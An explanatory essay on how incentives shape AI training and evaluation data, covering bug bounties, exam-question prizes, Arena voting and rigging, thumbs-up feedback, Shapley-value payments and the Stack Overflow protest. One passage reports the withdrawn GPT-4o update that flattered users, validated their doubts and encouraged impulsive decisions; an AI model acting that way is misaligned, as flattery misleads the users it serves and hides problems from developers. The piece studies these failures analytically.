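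Requiring proof of a flaw can help if the proof takes more work to produce than to check. Apple requires a working demonstration and may suspend people for 180 days if they repeatedly submit untested AI reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. It also limits how many reports a person can have open, and at least one report of a valid Mac flaw ran into that limit. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that the file-sharing project Nextcloud stopped paying and now wants screenshots showing that people checked their findings by hand. Screenshots are a weak test because someone still has to look at them. Stenberg says that a working demonstration, once a large part of a researcher's effort, now takes a prompt or two. It remains useful because the buyer can run it automatically and reject the report if the demonstration fails.

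Some senders want a verdict on their reports rather than the bounty. Bugcrowd's queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks in March 2026, and Bugcrowd traced part of the growth to security firms that seemed to be training AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from many accounts and used the verdicts as free expert labels to teach their systems which findings were valid. Cutting the reward wouldn't deter them. Bugcrowd now bans such accounts and asks for proof of identity after ten invalid reports.

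Buyers can also change what they pay for. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that supported Node.js's rewards, had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them before it paused payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes its operator as saying the balance between finding and fixing had shifted. Google has moved its Android rewards towards flaws that are harder for AI to find, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

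All of these are bounties on ordinary software, where a flaw can usually be reproduced. An AI developer can likewise rerun a prompt 100 times without a person reading anything, so a bounty with a fixed list of forbidden questions is fairly safe from floods of false reports. OpenAI's broader safety bounty is more exposed, because someone has to judge whether an agent's behaviour could plausibly cause material harm, and a chatbot can write a persuasive argument for almost any claim.

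### Questions that defeat models

Developers also pay for exam questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI published in 2025, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper. Questions went to human reviewers only if leading models failed them. The exam's public version has 2,500 questions.

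A model fails a question when its answer differs from the author's answer key. This can happen because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and a rule that rewards failure rewards both. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong key, and models match the key on 80% of the questions with a correct key and 2% of those with a wrong one. Models would then fail 239 questions, and 49 of those (about 21%) would have a wrong key.

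| | Submitted | Models match the key | Pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Questions with a wrong key | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 761 | 239 |

Of the 239 questions that pass, 49 (about 20%) have a wrong answer key. The share of faulty questions quadruples even if nobody cheats, and it rises further as models improve. If models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 sound questions would pass, and half of the exam would be faulty. A model that answered every question correctly would then score about 50%, and its developer might spend months trying to fix mistakes that were in the exam.

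The exam's human reviewers were supposed to remove faulty questions, but they didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching AI agent and human experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them. The exam's organisers estimated in their own review that about 18% of answers were disputed in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public questions. Experts can disagree about a correct answer, so these figures aren't exact error rates, but they are all well above the 5% in the example's original submissions.

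GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Its question writers earned a bonus when other experts in the field reached their answer, and another when skilled people from other fields, who could search the web, did not. The second bonus alone would have had the same flaw as the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, because people outside the field will almost always fail to match a wrong answer key. The first bonus discourages wrong keys, since experts who solve the question properly won't agree with them.

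In the example, suppose two experts answer each of the 239 questions without seeing the key. If each matches a sound key 75% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, independently, both match on 107 of the sound questions and on less than one of the faulty ones. But if both experts share the author's misconception on a fifth of the faulty questions, about ten faulty questions pass this check and make up 8% of the exam, still much lower than 20%.

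However, 83 sound questions disappear too, probably including some of the hardest. GPQA's experts agreed with the answer key only 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Paying for expert agreement also encourages question writers to favour questions that their colleagues can already answer over those that only one or two specialists understand. For the more specialised questions, an organiser could pay part of the prize at once and the rest after another specialist has had several days to work through the answer.

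## Users, volunteers and others who supply data without a wage

Many people give AI developers data with no prospect of a wage, bounty or prize. They vote on answers, let a company keep their conversations or press a thumbs-down button. Most get something in return, such as free use of a model, and what they have to do to get it affects the data much as a bonus would.

| What people get | Who is likely to take part | What earns it | Likely bias |
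|---|---|---|---|
| Free use of a model | People who want a strong model without paying | Sharing conversations, sometimes voting | Few confidential conversations, hasty votes |
| Recognition | Enthusiasts with spare time | Contributions that others can see or count | Many items from a few people |
| A share of revenue | People who already own a lot of material | Usually the amount supplied | Padding and near-duplicates |
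| Payment by value to the model | People with large or unusual collections | A better score on the buyer's test | Whatever the test rewards |

These biases are mostly predictions from the incentives, but some of the schemes have a record to check them against.

OpenAI has given some organisations free use of its models in return for their traffic. The offer, launched in December 2024, initially covered up to 11 million tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Sharing is off by default and unavailable to Enterprise customers. A law firm with confidential files would probably refuse anyway, while someone who runs the same automated test thousands of times a day has good reason to accept. Adverse selection may therefore also leave OpenAI with a lot of traffic it can learn little from.

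Recognition also has to be awarded on some basis. In the ESP Game, which appeared in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. Santy and colleagues recount that thousands of players produced millions of image labels this way. But typing "dog" was a better strategy than typing the breed, because the other player was more likely to type it too. The designers responded by banning words that earlier pairs had already matched on.

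When contributors receive a share of revenue, each one has almost no effect on the total, so the rule for dividing it matters most. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, pays contributors from its sales of AI training data according to how much of their material the datasets contain. This rule pays more to someone with 10,000 similar pictures of offices than to someone with 50 rare pictures.

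The sums can also be small. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public site where visitors compare two unnamed models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it sells detailed performance analytics to developers. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put its revenue at $100 million a year and its total votes at more than 82 million. If Arena gave its voters a full year's revenue, they would receive about $1.22 for each vote ever cast.

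A rival called Yupp did pay its voters. It launched with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users spent credits to question models and earned them back by rating the answers, with better feedback earning more. Some users could later exchange credits for cash, according to Failory, so the scheme was close to a piece rate. Yupp attracted 1.3 million users but announced its closure in March 2026 because it had not found enough demand, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Developers may have had enough data from elsewhere, so the weak demand doesn't show that the credits made the ratings worse.

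### Four datasets compared

| Dataset | Who supplied it | What they got | Size | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers | A place on a points table | 161,000 messages, 461,000 ratings | Mostly young men |
| WildChat (2024) | Visitors to a free chat page | Free use of ChatGPT | About 1 million conversations | No ratings, many toxic messages |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | A fee | 8,011 conversations | English only, some inconsistent ratings |
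| Arena (since 2023) | Anyone who visits | Free use of many models | More than 82 million votes | Self-selected voters, open to rigging |

Volunteers built the OpenAssistant dataset to give open-source developers an alternative to large companies' private data. It covers 35 languages, but people who volunteer to write chatbot answers are unusually interested in chatbots. Of the contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the respondents' median age was 26.

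WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT, paid for by the researchers, if they agreed to share their conversations. The page was on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and visitors didn't need an account. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of their messages as toxic, perhaps because anonymity attracted people who wanted to try things they wouldn't under their own names. This makes the data useful for studying misuse but a poor guide to what most people ask.

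PRISM recruited people through Prolific, asked about their background and values, and had them talk to 21 models. Because it chose whom to invite, it could draw samples that matched the populations of Britain and the United States. It also asked for some conversations about values and controversial subjects, which people might not have started on their own.

Arena has about 10,000 votes for every conversation in PRISM, but more votes don't correct for who casts them.

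### Who votes, and how carefully

The French government runs a similar comparison site in French. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the project, reports that the site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real problems. Free access does not necessarily produce the natural behaviour that Santy and colleagues hope for.

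The mix of voters affects which model wins. HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' age, ethnicity and politics, has collected 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A developer that trains on votes from mostly young visitors may therefore make its model worse for older users, and without a record of age it couldn't reweight the votes to correct this.

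Visitors to Arena learn the names of the two models only after they vote, so someone who is mainly curious about the names can click any button without reading the responses.

Some evidence suggests that voters read the responses they compare. *Search Arena* (2025) collected 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random votes would have agreed 50% of the time. If careful votes match the experts' 80% of the time and the rest are random, about 60% of the votes were careful. But if tastes differ so much that even careful votes match only 68% of the time, every vote could have been careful.

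*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site that ran for four days at a language-model conference and online. Its organisers kept 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes (77%), after removing those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers and those they considered noisy. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, presumably because even someone who skims notices an off-topic answer.

### Rigged votes and selective testing

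Bettors, like a company's supporters, have a stake in the result, because a market listed by Struct pays out based on which model has the top Arena score.

Two studies tested how many dishonest votes it would take to change Chatbot Arena's ranking. The site has more than 190 models, and only about 1% of comparisons involve any given model, so an attacker who waited for one model to appear would waste most of her time. But votes on other models also affect that model's rank, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes could be enough if the attacker used those comparisons too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put the number at about a thousand for a site without proper defences. Both studies used past votes or simulations, so they don't show that anyone has rigged the real ranking.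 Arena's developers worked with the second study's researchers on defences that make an attack much more expensive.

A model's score on Arena depends mostly on comparisons that involve the model, so Arena's 82 million votes protect a new model's score less than the total suggests. If a model has won 500 of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, another 100 votes in its favour would raise its score by about 32 points. If it had already won 5,000 of 10,000, the same 100 votes would add only about three.

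Even when every vote is honest, developers can also improve their scores by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best score. Arena allowed this, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score is typically off by six points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average.

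Arena replied that any developer may test several variants, and that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. The gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena sees private testing as a service that helps developers find their best model.

A bigger problem than luck is that a developer that repeatedly picks the variant Arena's voters like best will fit its model to their taste, and new votes from the same kind of people won't reveal this. Singh and colleagues tested a related effect by training a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when 70% of the training data came from Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a model judges the answers, so human voters might have noticed less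 improvement. Some of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several unreleased variants and shares the results and conversation data with the developer privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result. Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. This removes most of the luck from the final score, but the developer can still tune its model to the voters.

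### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A user who picks the better of two answers only has to compare them, while a user who gives a single answer a thumbs-down judges it against her own standard, which can change.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how Arena voters' standards changed, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Visitors could vote that both answers were bad, and the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often as before.

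Voters had apparently got used to better models, so a developer that tracked only the share of bad ratings would conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. The developer can correct for this by showing voters some old, unchanged models alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate the general drift. Subtracting it reduced the average rise in the share of bad ratings from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

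Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also record how an answer feels at the time. Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks about ibuprofen and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that tells her not to worry. If her blood pressure rises a month later, she won't go back and change the rating. How much weight the developer gives these ratings can determine which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward gives a cautious answer 2 points and the reassuring one 1, while a reward based on the ratings gives them 0 and 3. If the developer multiplies the ratings score by 0.2 and adds it to the main reward, the cautious answer scores higher, by 2 to 1.6. If the developer multiplies it by 0.5 instead, the reassuring answer scores higher, by 2.5 to 2.

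OpenAI made this kind of mistake with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. It first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, the user trials that the update had passed measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had used the same kind of rating, so the trials were likely to share its bias. Brazil had a similar problem when it used the same satellite system to punish deforestation and to measure it. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for flattery. The company has since added one and promised to hold back a model with behaviour problems even if users in a trial like it.

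The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves. But users gave those ratings without pay, so a developer can't eliminate misleading feedback just by not paying for it.

### Paying by value to the model

A developer could pay people according to how much their data improve its model. The best-known way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The buyer adds the contributors one at a time, notes how much each one improves the model on joining, and averages the result over every possible order:

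$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\,v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $S_i$ is the group that joined before person $i$, and $v$ is the value of a model trained on a group's data.

Suppose Ana and Ben supply similar conversations about medicines, and Chi supplies conversations about law. Ana's and Ben's data are each worth $60 alone, but only $80 together because they overlap. Chi's data always add $30 to the total.

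| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chi adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chi | $60 | $20 | $30 |
| Ana, Chi, Ben | $60 | $20 | $30 |
| Chi, Ana, Ben | $60 | $20 | $30 |
| Ben, Ana, Chi | $20 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Chi, Ana | $20 | $60 | $30 |
| Chi, Ben, Ana | $20 | $60 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$40** | **$40** | **$30** |

The payments add up to $110, the value of the whole dataset. The rule looks fair because Ana and Ben split the loss from their overlap equally.

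If Ana opens a second account and submits the same data again, the model is still worth $110. But at least one of her accounts now comes before Ben in two thirds of the orders, up from half. Ben's payment falls to $33.33, and Ana's two accounts together receive $46.67. With nine accounts, she would get $56 and Ben would get $24.

Ana can also gain by splitting her data between two accounts without copying anything. If half of her conversations would be worth $45 alone and add $15 to the value of Ben's, splitting them raises her total to $43.33. She gains because the first half of a collection usually improves a model more than the second.

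In *A Marketplace for Data* (2019), Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed a correction that lowers the payment for data that resemble someone else's. Suppose the buyer halves the payment for a submission once for every other submission identical to it. Ana's two accounts would then get $23.33 between them, less than the $40 she gets for submitting once. But two nurses who independently report the same dangerous answer would also lose half their pay, and Ana could reduce Ben's pay by submitting a copy of his data. Checking identities and removing duplicates before the calculation would avoid some of these problems, but not if Ana rewords her copies.

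The calculation also requires far more training as the number of contributors grows, because the buyer has to train a model on every possible group of them. Three contributors form seven groups, but 20 form over a million, so in practice buyers would have to estimate the values from a sample of groups. The values also depend on how the buyer tests the model. If the buyer measures value by thumbs-up ratings, it will pay the most for conversations that teach the model to flatter.

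### When contributors feel used

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions for free. In May 2024 the site's owner announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to their posts. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that some users altered or deleted their answers in protest, and that the site suspended many of those users. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* covers one of the protesters, a designer at Epic Games.

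Stack Overflow's chief executive put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. But most of those users presumably only read the site, so a better comparison would be with the number who regularly write good answers. The terms of use gave the site a permanent licence to every post. Moderators restored altered answers, and copies of the originals existed elsewhere, so the protest probably corrupted little data. Stack Overflow had more to lose if its experts wrote fewer answers afterwards.

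Nobody has measured that loss well. Santy and colleagues link the protests to a later decline in activity, but programmers had been taking their questions to chatbots since late 2022, which would have reduced activity anyway.

The Stack Overflow users who protested became less willing to help when they learned that companies would profit from work they had done for other programmers. This was not crowding out, in which payment weakens people's wish to help, because Stack Overflow had never paid them. An AI developer that mistook it for crowding out could use that as an excuse to keep paying contributors nothing, even though they are angry partly because others make money from their work and they don't.

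Money might not have satisfied them either, because many complained that nobody had asked for their consent. Arena's visitors, by contrast, get free models and come to the site to compare them, although investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A site like Stack Overflow could ask its contributors before selling their posts, but it would lose the posts of those who refuse. If its best experts refuse most often, the developer will train on everyone else's answers.
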